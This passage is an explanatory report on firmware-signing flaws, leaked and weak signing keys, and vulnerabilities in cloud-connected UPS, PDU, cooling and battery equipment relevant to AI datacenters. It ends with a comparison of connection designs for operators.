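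The second fix required the table to be in one particular place and to list a region covering that place, but the BMC did not check that the table it read was the one Supermicro had signed. Ivanov (2026) adds in *Have you patched?* that on the older type of firmware, Supermicro had also removed the checks from its first fix, so attackers could again add their own entries. Binarly got past the second fix on both types of board. Supermicro released a third set of patches in January 2026.

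The third fix requires the table that the BMC reads to be part of the signed data. Altering the table therefore changes the hash, and the BMC rejects the file. The first two fixes had blocked particular ways of arranging a false file, while this one removes the attacker's control over what the BMC checks. Binarly reviewed the new code and concluded that it stops this whole type of attack.

Two weaknesses remain. Supermicro did not replace its signing key, so the old, flawed firmware versions still have valid signatures. The BMC rejects them only because the new rules forbid how their contents are arranged, and Ivanov recommends a new key as the proper fix. On the X13SEM-F, Supermicro also put the new check in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the old one ran in a separate, protected environment. An intruder with full control of that operating system might be able to skip the check.

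The X13SEM-F has a hardware root of trust that should have been a second barrier, but at startup it verified only the bootloader. Binarly altered the next program in the sequence, and the BMC ran it whether the root of trust was on or off. Binarly still advises owners to turn the feature on, which is sensible.

### What an attacker needed first

An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC to upload a false firmware file. That is an obstacle, but not always a high one, because some BMCs still have their factory passwords and a flaw like the one in AMI's code can let an intruder skip the login.

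An attacker could also trick a legitimate administrator into installing a doctored file. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes this attack, which signature checks are supposed to prevent. Binarly advises administrators to compare each file's hash with the one that Supermicro publishes. This helps if the file came from somewhere else, but not if the attacker controls the web page that supplies both the file and the hash.

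Someone with administrator access to a BMC can already switch the server off or reinstall its operating system. The flaw mainly lets an attacker make that access permanent. An owner who discovers a stolen password can lock the thief out by changing it, but this does not work if the thief has replaced the firmware.

Supermicro knew of no malicious use of any of these flaws. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the official record for one of the January 2026 flaws, includes a CISA assessment from the same month. CISA found no exploitation of that flaw and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack, but rated its technical impact as total.

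### Supermicro's response and the state of the patches

Supermicro confirmed Binarly's findings each time and released fixes. Binarly reported one of the last two flaws on October 16, 2025, Supermicro confirmed it eight days later, and the public advisory followed on January 17, 2026. Three months is ordinary for one round of repairs, but the full process took a year because it needed three rounds.

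Supermicro scored both remaining flaws at 7.2, which is high severity. Its January 2026 advisory lists patched firmware versions for about 120 motherboards and chassis modules, from the X11 generation to the X14. These include the H13DSG-OM, which Supermicro identifies elsewhere as a product for AMD's MI300X AI accelerator. Some boards need an intermediate version before the final one. Supermicro said in the advisory that it was still testing and validating affected products, so owners need to check the release notes for their own board.

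Operators who installed the 2025 fixes but no later updates are still vulnerable. They are arguably worse off than before, because Binarly has published working demonstration files for the flaws in those versions. They need the January 2026 release or a later one to fix the signature flaws. That update does not address the further problems runZero found in Supermicro's BMC firmware in August.

### Why an implant survives a reinstall

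Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the drives doesn't remove malicious code from the BMC, because the BMC's firmware is stored on a separate flash memory chip on the motherboard. The BMC also has its own processor, which, as TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025) explains, runs independently of the server's main one. Malicious code in the BMC can attack the new operating system again through the functions that administrators use for remote repairs. Malicious UEFI firmware also survives a reinstall or a change of drives because it too is stored on a motherboard chip.

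Goodin (2025), in *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, wrote that such infections are impossible to detect or remove without unusual protections. "Unremovable" is slightly too strong, because a technician can rewrite the chip with an external device or replace the motherboard. Either method requires someone to handle every suspect machine, which could take weeks in a datacenter with thousands of servers. A normal firmware update is quicker but unreliable, because an infected BMC can fake it, as iLOBleed did.

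If a company that rents out whole servers only wipes the drives between customers, one customer could leave a firmware implant for the next.

### The MSI leak

All of these attacks by Binarly exploited flaws in Supermicro's signature check, without needing the company's signing key. An attacker who has stolen a company's key can get malicious firmware past a check that works correctly. In April 2023 the ransomware group Money Message attacked the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and later released 1.5 terabytes of its data, including UEFI firmware source code and several kinds of private key.

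Four of the keys were for Boot Guard, a feature of Intel processors that verifies the first part of the UEFI firmware before running it. An attacker who has one of these keys and can install firmware on an affected MSI machine can sign that firmware so that the machine accepts it as genuine from startup.

*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) counts the products affected by this leak and by two others that exposed Boot Guard keys.

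| Leak | Private keys exposed | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| LC/FC, October 2022 | 5 for Boot Guard, 1 for another Intel component | 47, from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel |
| MSI, April 2023 | 4 for Boot Guard | 116 from MSI |
| MSI, April 2023 | 27 for signing firmware images | 57 from MSI |
| MSI, April 2023 | 1 Intel OEM key | 14, from several makers |
| Clevo, early 2025 | 2 for Boot Guard | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

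The MSI figures overlap to an unknown extent, so adding them would be misleading. Binarly (2023) earlier reported 166 products with leaked Boot Guard keys, and the later report does not explain its lower figure. MSI is best known for personal computers, and none of the counts lists servers separately.

The companies disagreed about the extent of the leak. ServeTheHome (2023) published a statement from Intel that system manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys, so the leaked keys were not Intel's own signing keys. Supermicro told the same site that, based on its current review, the leak did not affect its products. Two months later, Binarly named Supermicro among the makers affected by the leaked Intel OEM key.

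In the Clevo case, someone left two unencrypted private keys in a publicly downloadable firmware update package. Binarly then found the matching keys in firmware for Gigabyte machines, whose owners would have had no reason to follow news about Clevo.

### Why a key in hardware is hard to revoke

The machine's maker sets up Boot Guard by burning a hash that identifies its key into fuses, tiny switches that nobody can reset. This protects well against an intruder substituting a different key, but it also prevents the maker from replacing a key after a theft. MSI can sign its new firmware with a new key, but machines already in use will require the old one for as long as they run.

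BMC chips have the same limitation. *Secure Boot & Image Signing*, a tutorial for the widely used AST2600 chip, warns developers that they cannot change or revoke a key hash after burning it into the chip's fuses.

Designers can plan for the theft of a key. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* describes a design in which the permanent key verifies only the first small program, and that program verifies the rest with a second key. The second key can be stored in a separate memory chip that staff can rewrite only after changing a jumper (a physical switch) on the board. If a thief steals the second key, the maker can replace it, though someone has to visit each machine. Theft of the permanent key would still be a disaster, but the maker uses that key less often and can guard it more closely.

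Without such a plan, leaked keys stay in use for years. In Matrosov and Pagani's scan, the share of firmware that depended on leaked Boot Guard keys peaked among releases from around 2023. Some firmware released in 2025 still depended on them, even excluding the new Clevo leak. Makers have little choice, because an old machine will not start with firmware signed with a different key.

Certificate expiry dates also appear not to stop devices from trusting old keys. A separate Intel component checks some of the most privileged UEFI code and comes with a certificate that has an expiry date. Of 21,610 firmware images containing this component, over 67% had an expired certificate. Binarly does not consider this a security problem in itself.

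### PKfail

Whoever has the private half of a machine's platform key, the top key in UEFI secure boot, can change the lists of permitted and forbidden software. AMI gave device makers a test version of this key, probably as an example, and expected them to replace it with their own. Many did not, and hundreds of products went on sale with a key whose certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". Binarly disclosed the problem as PKfail in July 2024, having found an untrusted key of this kind in about 10% of the firmware in its collection.

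The label was reason enough not to use the key, since AMI had given it to many companies. Then the private half of one such key became public. *PKfail* (2024), slides from a conference talk, traces the leak to a repository that someone created on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2023. The owner deleted the repository in May, and AMI had the remaining copies removed in June, but the Internet Archive had already saved it. TechSpot dates the leak to 2022, but the slides are better evidence because they give exact days. An attacker with this key and administrator control of an affected machine could install malware that starts before the operating system, even with secure boot on.

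Binarly's white paper on PKfail traces the first public report of AMI test keys in finished products to 2016, but manufacturers were still shipping products with those keys eight years later.

The aftermath has been more encouraging than that of the MSI leak. The number of affected devices rose until Binarly's announcement and then fell sharply, and by May 2025 Binarly had found none among devices released that year. Supermicro had used the test key in some products and fixed them. The key was also easier to replace because the platform key is stored in rewritable memory. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, told owners to install new UEFI firmware or use a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the key, and devices keep the old key until their owners do one of these.

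Binarly's scan also showed that the number of platform keys varies widely between companies. From 2021 to 2024 it found 154 in Lenovo's firmware, 28 in Dell's, four in Supermicro's and two in HPE's. As in the example of the 1,000 devices, fewer keys are easier to protect, but the theft of one does more damage.

### Other test keys

Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* reported a similar problem in the BMCs of several Supermicro servers. The BMCs' root of trust relied on a key named "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST". The BMC tries several keys during startup and continues if any one matches, so one weak key weakens the whole check (Binarly, 2024).

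Supermicro rejected the finding, replying that the key had not leaked and that it protected the test key as carefully as its production keys. Binarly accepted the first point but doubted the second, partly because the production certificates appeared to come from specialised hardware for storing keys and had shorter lifetimes. A test key is dangerous only if someone else gets it, but AMI's key was also secret until it appeared on GitHub. The name on Supermicro's test key also suggests that its creators never meant customers to depend on it. In September 2025 the latest firmware for the X13SEM-F still used the key.

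AMD's processors, including the EPYC models common in servers, run on microcode, low-level instructions that AMD can update. The processors check a signature on each update, but Google's security team found that AMD had built this check around an example key printed in a NIST publication. With that key, the researchers could forge microcode that the processors accepted. An attacker would need administrator rights on the server, but Supermicro warned that the flaw could remove the protection that AMD's processors give to confidential virtual machines. Cloud customers use these machines to keep their data private from the company that runs the server, whose staff have administrator rights.

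### Lists of forbidden software

Sometimes the key is safe but its owner has signed something dangerous. Early in 2025, Binarly found a UEFI program with a serious flaw and a valid Microsoft signature. Most computers trust the key behind that signature because Microsoft also uses it to sign the program that lets Linux start under secure boot. Revoking the key would stop many healthy machines from starting. Secure boot therefore has a list of forbidden programs, which lets a computer block one bad program while still trusting the key.

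The list only works if every machine has an up-to-date copy. Binarly found that Microsoft's version blocked some programs that were missing from the version published by the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard. Makers who used the Forum's list left their customers open to a publicly known attack for more than six months.

Replacing keys is slow even with years to prepare, and a company whose key is stolen has no time to prepare. Microsoft's 2011 secure boot certificates expired in June 2026, and their replacements date from 2023. Supermicro released UEFI updates to add the new certificates and expected most systems to switch automatically. Machines with only the old certificates no longer receive security updates for the software that starts Windows.

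### Short keys and the factoring of RSA-896

Attackers can also calculate a signing key. An RSA public key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. The public key is in every device that checks signatures, and often in the firmware file too, so an attacker can try to factor the number without breaking into anything. The defence is to use a number too large to factor.

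On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number from a public challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The previous record, 862 bits, was 16 days old.

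Many older systems use 1024-bit keys. Factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, or roughly 900 GPU-years, by the standard formula for the best general factoring method. Ten thousand GPUs could do that in about a month if the work divided evenly, but the later stages divide less well, so in practice it would take longer. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $16 million. That is too much for most criminals, but a government could easily pay it, and an AI company already has the GPUs. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports Weis's view that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of datacenter GPUs. If a supplier signed the firmware for a whole product line with one 1024-bit key, factoring that key once would be enough to forge updates for every device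 in the line.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys and also cut the cost of forging signatures, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The forgery work follows a September announcement by Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues, who forged 1024-bit signatures without factoring the key, in a few months on a university's computers. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) explains that this attack works only on "textbook" or blind RSA. It should not affect ordinary firmware signing, which adds a fixed pattern of extra data, called padding, before computing the signature, but factoring the key breaks both kinds.

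It is unclear how many datacenter devices still trust 1024-bit keys. The Supermicro BMCs that Binarly studied generally don't, since they use 4096-bit keys for updates. Equipment designed before about 2013 is the most likely to have short keys, particularly if its supplier has stopped releasing firmware. McPherrin (2026) points out in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that the web moved away from 1024-bit keys over a decade ago. McPherrin used a desktop computer to factor a 512-bit key that the Netscape browser had trusted in 1999. The key was harmless by then because Netscape had removed it in 2002. A browser maker can remove a weak key with a software update, but a device with a weak key in its fuses will trust that key for as long as the device is in use.

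Operators can ask suppliers for the key length of each device, or have an engineer read it from the public key. If the key is in rewritable memory, the supplier can install a longer one through an update signed with the old key. The supplier must do this before anyone factors the old key, because an attacker who has factored it could also sign updates that the device would accept. If the key is permanent or the supplier no longer exists, the owner can only isolate or replace the device.

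Longer keys are still safe from public methods. By the same formula, a 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. On December 2, 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no method and saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) found no public evidence for social media claims that an AI company had broken 2048-bit keys.

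RSA will eventually have to be replaced, because a large enough quantum computer could break it at any practical key length. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the subject, gives NIST's dates as 2030 for discouraging its use and 2035 for disallowing it. The replacements may need replacing too. Several of them rely on lattice cryptography, and a panel of cryptographers called CIRG has published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings about it. Hardware makers therefore have good reason to allow for a change of method as well as key. Power equipment often stays in service for 15 years or more, so a device bought today with a permanent 2048-bit RSA key could still be running well after 2035.

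## Backup power and power strips managed through vendor clouds

A weak firmware check is more dangerous in a device that stays in contact with its maker's cloud. In March 2022 the security company Armis disclosed three flaws, together called TLStorm, in Smart-UPS backup power units from APC, a Schneider Electric brand. Two let an attacker in through the units' link to Schneider's cloud, and the third let the attacker install altered firmware and keep that access.

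Smart-UPS units are mostly small machines for server rooms and network cabinets. Large AI datacenters protect their servers with much bigger UPS systems, so TLStorm itself would probably not have shut down such a datacenter. It is still an unusually clear example of how a cloud connection can give attackers access to power equipment.

### TLStorm and the SmartConnect link

Newer Smart-UPS models have SmartConnect, a feature that lets the owner manage the unit through a Schneider web portal. The portal also offers new firmware when Schneider releases it. According to Armis (2022), a unit with this feature connects to the cloud automatically when it starts and reconnects whenever it loses the connection.

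The connection uses TLS, the encryption standard that also protects web pages. Before any data passes, the two sides must agree on secret keys and the server must prove its identity, which is the only way the UPS can verify that it has reached Schneider.

Most firewalls block incoming connections but allow devices inside the network to connect out. Owners could therefore use SmartConnect behind an ordinary firewall without adding special rules. However, the firewall offered little protection if a device connected to a server controlled by someone other than Schneider.

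According to Schneider Electric's *SEVD-2022-067-02* (2022), both TLS flaws were in how the UPS handled the cloud's reply. In one, the UPS copied a reassembled message into memory without checking that it would fit, and an attacker could use the overflow to run code. In the other, a malformed connection could bypass the identity check, so the UPS would accept an attacker as the cloud. Neither attack needed a password or any action by the owner, but the attacker had to be able to intercept or redirect the UPS's traffic, for example from another machine on the same network.

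Access of this kind would normally end when the owner closed the connection or restarted the unit, but the firmware flaw could let an attacker keep it. Armis found that most Smart-UPS models did not correctly sign or validate upgrades, so an attacker could replace the firmware with a version that ran every time the unit started. Schneider described the same flaw more narrowly, as a danger "if a key is leaked". The two accounts are compatible, because if a device checks its updates with a stored secret instead of a public key, anyone who buys one and takes it apart may be able to extract that secret.

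GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists the firmware flaw with a severity of 8.9 out of 10 but a high attack complexity. The flaw also affected models with no cloud link, which accept new firmware over the local network or from a Schneider program.

### What Armis did to a UPS

A UPS is a power converter run by software, so whoever controls the software can affect the hardware. The simplest attack is to switch off the output, which cuts power to everything plugged into the unit. Armis used altered code to overload a unit until a capacitor burst. Binary Defense, another security company, said this left the device in a cloud of electrolyte gas.

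Schneider said in its advisory that its units meet safety standards such as UL 1778, and that its tests include deliberately faulted components. Those tests cover accidental failures, but malicious code can repeat a harmful action until something breaks. Armis showed that the remaining protections in at least one model did not prevent this. It destroyed a single unit in a laboratory, which is far from demonstrating a datacenter fire. For most operators, the loss of power would matter more than the physical damage.

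### Schneider's fixes

| Flaw | What the unit would do | Affected series | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-22805 | Run an attacker's code | SmartConnect models in the SMT, SMC, SMTL, SCL and SMX series | Full |
| CVE-2022-22806 | Accept a false cloud | The same SmartConnect models | Full |
| CVE-2022-0715 | Accept altered firmware | The same SmartConnect models, and other units in the SMT, SMC, SMX, SCL, SRC, SRT, SRTL, XU, XP and CSH2 series | Partial |

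The fixed SmartConnect versions are 04.6 for the SMT series, 04.3 for the SMC and 15.0 for the other three. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2022-22806* (2022) lists all earlier SMT and SMC versions as vulnerable. For the signing flaw, Schneider promised only a "partial remediation" that reduces the risk. It removed the SURTD series from the list of affected products after finding that the flaw did not affect it.

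Binary Defense listed fixes for only the SMT and SMC series and told owners of other models to unplug the network cable or turn SmartConnect off. Schneider Electric's *Security Notification* (2022) had reached its seventh version by November 21, more than eight months after the disclosure. That version added fixes for the SRTL series and for more SMT, SMC and SMX models. Schneider planned no fixes for some other models it had phased out, and advised their owners to buy replacements.

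The SmartConnect cloud link had exposed the units, but it was also the quickest and easiest way to patch them, because owners only had to accept the new firmware when it appeared in the portal. Owners without SmartConnect had to run Schneider's upgrade program or use a network management card. Installing the fix disabled later updates through the card until Schneider released another version.

### Dataprobe: a cloud that did not check ownership

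Dataprobe's iBoot-PDU is a power distribution unit whose outlets users can switch on and off from a web page. Owners once had to choose between putting that page on the internet, where attackers could find it, and giving up remote control. Dataprobe's cloud service seemed to solve this problem, because the PDU keeps a constant session with the cloud and the owner logs in there.

In 2022 Claroty, a company that secures industrial equipment, found that the cloud service checked whether a visitor had a valid account but not whether that account owned the PDU (*Jumping NAT to Shut Down Electric Devices*). Device numbers were also easy to guess, so any customer could open the management page of any other customer's PDU, even one behind a firewall.

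That page should still have required a login, but Claroty found an old page, apparently left over from internal testing, that did not, and used it to run code on the PDU. From there an attacker could switch off the outlets or try to move further into the network. Unlike TLStorm, this attack did not require impersonating the vendor's cloud, because it went through the real one.

Claroty reported seven flaws. Two scored 9.8 out of 10, the ownership flaw scored 8.6, and the other four scored 5.3. CISA's *Dataprobe iBoot-PDU (Update A)* (2022) later added five more, with scores from 6.5 to 8.5. In one of these, the PDU stored its owner's cloud username and password in a plain text file. An intruder in one PDU could read the file and take over everything else on that account, including equipment at other sites. Dataprobe fixed the original seven flaws in firmware version 1.42.06162022, and CISA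 knew of no public exploits.

The number of PDUs at risk is hard to estimate. Claroty cites a July 2021 Censys scan that found 2,617 devices for managing power outlets on the open internet, about 31% of them (roughly 810) from Dataprobe. The scan did not count PDUs that connected only through the cloud. Moving a PDU behind a firewall, as is usually advised, would have removed it from the count, but Claroty could still have reached it through the cloud.

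### Trellix's 2023 study

Owners who had installed Dataprobe's fix needed another a year later. In August 2023, Trellix's *The Threat Lurking in Data Centers* reported five new flaws in the iBoot-PDU and four in PowerPanel Enterprise, CyberPower's software for managing datacenter equipment.

| Type of flaw | Dataprobe iBoot-PDU | CyberPower PowerPanel Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Login bypass | 9.8 and 7.5 | 7.2 and 7.5 |
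| Running commands after login | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Password built into the product | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Crashing the device | 7.5 | none reported |

Trellix calls all five Dataprobe flaws critical, although only one scores above 9, the critical range on the standard scale. The scores also understate the danger a little because an attacker can combine the flaws, as with those in AMI's products. Trellix did so to get full access to both products.

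The CyberPower flaws could do more damage at one site because PowerPanel lets staff configure and monitor the power equipment from a single place, whereas a PDU controls only its own outlets. An intruder in PowerPanel gets the same view and controls as staff, without needing a separate flaw in each device.

Trellix found no malicious use of any of the nine flaws. It compared the possible consequences with those of Stuxnet and WannaCry, two highly damaging pieces of malware, but that comparison is exaggerated for products whose uses include digital signs and remote telecoms sites. It advised owners to install PowerPanel 2.6.9 and iBoot firmware 1.44.08042023, keep both products off the internet, and turn off remote access through Dataprobe's cloud as a further precaution.

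A larger cloud can expose far more equipment. BeyondMachines' *Claroty Team82 reports multiple vulnerabilities in OvrC Cloud, one critical* describes flaws in OvrC, a service for managing internet-connected devices, that together gave control of about 10 million devices. The vendor apparently updated the platform without customers having to do anything. A vendor can fix a flaw in its cloud software for every customer at once, but a flaw in device firmware remains until each owner installs the update.

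### Flaws found in 2025 and 2026

The most serious flaws found recently are in the devices' own network interfaces, and an attacker can exploit them without going through the vendor's cloud. Claroty examined two network cards for Vertiv's Liebert UPS units, the IS-UNITY-DP and the RDU101, and found two flaws, each with a severity score of 9.8. CISA listed the fixed versions in 2025, and Claroty's *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* gave the details in June 2026.

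One flaw let an attacker skip the login on the card's web page and upload a new configuration or firmware. The other let an attacker run code on the card; it required a login, which the first flaw could bypass. The attacker could then command the UPS to turn off its output.

Claroty tested a second-hand card running from a bench power supply, because it couldn't afford a UPS. It proved that it could change the card's password and log in. Claroty also says it was able to shut off connected devices, but for a real load this is an inference from the functions available after login, though a fairly safe one. Large datacenters use the equipment these cards belong to, so the finding is more relevant to an AI site than TLStorm was.

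Vertiv fixed the RDU101 in version 1.9.1.2 and the IS-UNITY in version 8.4.3.1. An unpatched card would be vulnerable under all four connection designs compared below if an intruder could reach its web page from inside the site.

Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026) announced a second set of findings on the same day, in Trane's Tracer SC+ cooling controller. The five flaws have severity scores from 5.8 to 8.1 and include built-in passwords and an outdated encryption method. ChannelLife Australia reported that an attacker who combined them could take control without a login. Trane's fix is version 6.30.2313.

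In March, CISA (2026) also listed a notice for WebCTRL, Automated Logic's building-control server, and in May CISA (2026) listed one for ABB's network card for PowerValue UPS units. CERT@VDE, a German centre that collects such warnings, carried a June notice about PowerChute Serial Shutdown, a Schneider program that shuts computers down safely when a UPS battery runs low. PowerChute runs on the operator's own machines, so staying off the vendor's cloud would not have protected operators from its flaws.

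### How much datacenter equipment can an attacker reach?

Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, a 2026 report on more than 750,000 devices in some of the world's largest datacenters, found very little power or cooling equipment directly on the internet. Much more of it was "one hop away", meaning next to a system that makes risky connections to the internet.

| Equipment | Devices | Directly on the internet | One hop away |
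|---|---|---|---|
| PDUs | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 (41%) |
| Cooling | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 (33%) |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 (19%) |
| Building management | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 (14%) |
| All infrastructure | 174,577 | 993 | 32,157 (18%) |

The report says that 0.4% of infrastructure devices are directly exposed, but its own counts give 0.6%. The difference does not affect the argument. A device one hop away may still be hard to attack, since an intruder must first take over the neighbouring system and then find a weakness in the device. Claroty sells products for finding these exposures, so it has a reason to choose a broad measure.

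Its figures on the devices are harder to dismiss. Of 16,057 UPS units, 86% communicated over protocols that Claroty considers insecure. The most common was Modbus, an old industrial protocol that doesn't authenticate the sender of a command. Nearly a quarter of the UPS units and 59% of the power monitors ran outdated firmware. An intruder on the same network could control many of these devices without exploiting a software flaw.

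### Have attackers used these routes?

The confirmed break-ins to UPS units used simple methods. Three weeks after Armis disclosed TLStorm, CISA and the US Department of Energy warned about attacks on internet-connected units. IT Chronicles' *Is Your Data Center Uninterruptible Power Supply Exposed* reports that the agencies blamed unchanged default passwords. NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, repeated the warning and told organisations to find every UPS and take it off the internet.

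In April 2026, the pro-Russian hacker group Killnet said that it had access to 120,000 UPS devices on 6,000 networks, after attacks on the French datacenter STOR and on Alpha Technologies, which supplies backup power. The claim is best treated as unproven. Claroty treats it as a significant breach, but its source is a post on X by the threat intelligence company Vecert, and the figures are the attackers' own. Images of control screens show at most that someone could view the equipment, and switching it off may require different permissions. *Killnet Cyber Attacks (2022-2023)* (2025) found that the group's earlier campaigns mostly flooded websites and services with traffic, which takes much less skill than breaking into UPS devices.

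Attacks on cooling equipment are well established, although the known victims are not datacenters. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) reported that attackers disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets in October 2026. Shops in at least eleven other European countries were also targets. *U.S. Agencies Warn Refrigeration Controller Attacks Could Cause Fires and Inventory Losses* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the intruders raised temperatures to as much as 50°C in some cases or forced the units to defrost. They got in through controllers reachable from the internet.

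Someone also raised temperature and defrost settings at three of the French blood service's plasma stores, and the service traced this to an incident at a refrigeration supplier. This is the closest of these cases to an attack through a vendor, but the service did not explain how the intruders got from the supplier to the stores.

Owners reacted quickly. Between October 9 and November 5, Censys saw the number of exposed Danfoss StoreView systems fall from 3,004 to 708, and Copeland XWEB controllers from 3,708 to 2,420. In March, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) had passed on a warning about flaws in older XWEB versions, but it isn't clear that the attackers used them. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) described an earlier attack in which refrigerant escaped into the atmosphere, and was surprised by how well the attackers knew the system's design and safety weaknesses.

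A datacenter's cooling controllers do much the same job as a supermarket's, and servers overheat far faster than food spoils. The supermarkets' main mistake was to connect the controllers directly to the internet. Claroty found only one cooling device connected that way among the 3,695 in its datacenter sample, so an attacker would usually need another way in, such as a vendor's service.

### Four ways to connect power and cooling equipment

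Operators can choose between four broad designs, as they can for grid inverters and large batteries. SmartConnect and Dataprobe's cloud were both optional links that owners could turn off.

| Design | What an attacker gains from the vendor's account | What fails if the cloud is down | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link that must always be on | Every command the service offers, at any time | Remote control, and any function that runs in the cloud | The ability to disconnect when someone finds a flaw |
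| Optional link | The same commands, while the link is on | Remote control, until staff switch to local tools | Some convenience whenever the link is off |
| Outbound-only monitoring | Readings, but no control | The vendor's diagnosis and early warnings | Remote repairs, and money for extra equipment |
| Local management | No direct access | New downloads from the vendor | The vendor's monitoring, and staff time for updates |

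**A cloud connection that must always be on** helps an attacker most, because customers cannot respond to a stolen vendor account by disconnecting. A sensibly designed UPS would still switch to its battery during a cloud outage, because the unit itself has to trigger the switch within milliseconds. But staff might not receive the alarm or be able to change a setting until the service returned.

An optional cloud link is as dangerous as a mandatory one while it is on, but the operator can turn it off in an emergency, as Binary Defense and Trellix both advised. To do that, somebody has to know the link exists. SmartConnect units connected automatically at startup, so an owner who never used the portal could still have been exposed. It is safer to have the link off by default and to have local tools that staff have practised using.

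**Outbound-only monitoring** can mean either a firewall that allows only outgoing connections or a link that physically cannot carry data back. The firewall still lets replies in, and the TLStorm attack reached the UPS through the reply to a connection the UPS had opened. A one-way link needs hardware such as a data diode, which has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. A cheaper option is a separate computer that collects the readings and forwards them to the vendor. This keeps the vendor from connecting directly to the UPS, but an intruder who takes over that computer might be able to send the UPS commands.

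An attacker could also use the readings to learn when a battery is weak or the cooling is close to its limit, and so when an attack by another route would do the most damage. Exposing the readings is a much smaller risk than letting the attacker switch off the power.

**Local management** removes the vendor's account as a direct route for attackers, and staff check updates before installing them. A tampered file could still get through, so the weak signature check in Smart-UPS units mattered even for models without a cloud link. The Vertiv flaws show that a local web page can be as weak as a cloud service. If staff fall behind on updates, the site will be running old firmware, like the power monitors in Claroty's sample.

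For an AI datacenter, one-way monitoring with locally installed updates looks like the best compromise. The vendor can still spot a failing battery, and a technician can fix it. Smaller sites without staff on hand may reasonably prefer an optional cloud link, because an unpatched UPS that nobody watches is also a risk.

Many datacenters feed each server from two PDUs, but this redundancy doesn't help if an attacker steals a vendor account that controls both or a signing key used for both. An operator that wants the vendor's remote service could connect one PDU to it and locally manage the other, which would preferably come from a different maker.

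## Inverters and batteries with remote access

An operator can buy its two PDUs from different makers, but it can't easily combine parts from different makers in a large battery. Suppliers sell the battery as a linked system, and the buyer usually can't replace its controller with another company's, according to the *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report* (2024) from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory.

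AI campuses are installing more inverters and batteries. A large battery can power a site during a grid fault, store power from solar panels, and smooth the swings in demand when thousands of GPUs start or stop work at once. xAI, for example, has installed Tesla's Megapack batteries at its datacenter in Memphis. Most of the public evidence about the security of this equipment comes from solar farms, grid batteries and homes, and only some of it applies to datacenters.

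### How a battery system fits together

The cells store the energy and contain no electronics. The battery controller, which engineers call the battery management system, monitors and protects them.

The power conversion system connects the battery cells to the site's alternating current. It contains one or more inverters and works in both directions so that the battery can charge and discharge. Its software also helps keep voltage and frequency steady, and some systems can restart a power network after a blackout.

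A site controller coordinates these parts. Suppose a training run resumes and the campus needs an extra 20 megawatts for a few minutes. The site controller detects the rise through a meter and signals the power conversion system to supply 20 megawatts. The inverters increase their output while the battery controller monitors the cells, and the battery controller can still disconnect them if they get too hot.

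Most sites also connect to a cloud service. Idaho National Laboratory found that many, and perhaps all, battery sites and manufacturers use remote communications to monitor and manage their fleets. Some cloud services only store readings, while others control when hundreds of batteries charge and discharge.

### What a supplier can read, command and update

Cell makers collect readings throughout a battery's working life to catch early signs of failure. CATL, a Chinese company and the world's largest battery maker, has said that it keeps monitoring its storage projects after they start operating. Fire investigators often require this data, so removing the link that carries it reduces safety. The usual advice is to make monitoring one-way and keep it separate from control. Idaho National Laboratory found that these links are poorly documented at most installations.

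A supplier with control access can also send commands to start or stop charging, limit the power, or change how the inverters respond to a grid disturbance. The timing can matter more than the command itself, since an attacker who secretly drained a battery overnight could leave a campus without backup for an outage the next morning. False readings from meters and sensors can have the same effect, because the site controller acts on them.

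Firmware updates give a supplier the most power, since new firmware can change the limits on commands. Idaho National Laboratory considers remote updates necessary for security but cites the SolarWinds attack as a warning. In 2020, state-backed hackers added malicious code to SolarWinds' network software before the company certified it and sent it to customers.

The supplier is rarely the only outside party with access, and each company with a connection gives an attacker another possible way in. The laboratory describes a battery site in Texas that one power company developed and sold to a second, which hired another firm to operate and maintain it. A French company then acquired the assets in 2023. The local utility buys the electricity but doesn't own, run or maintain the site.

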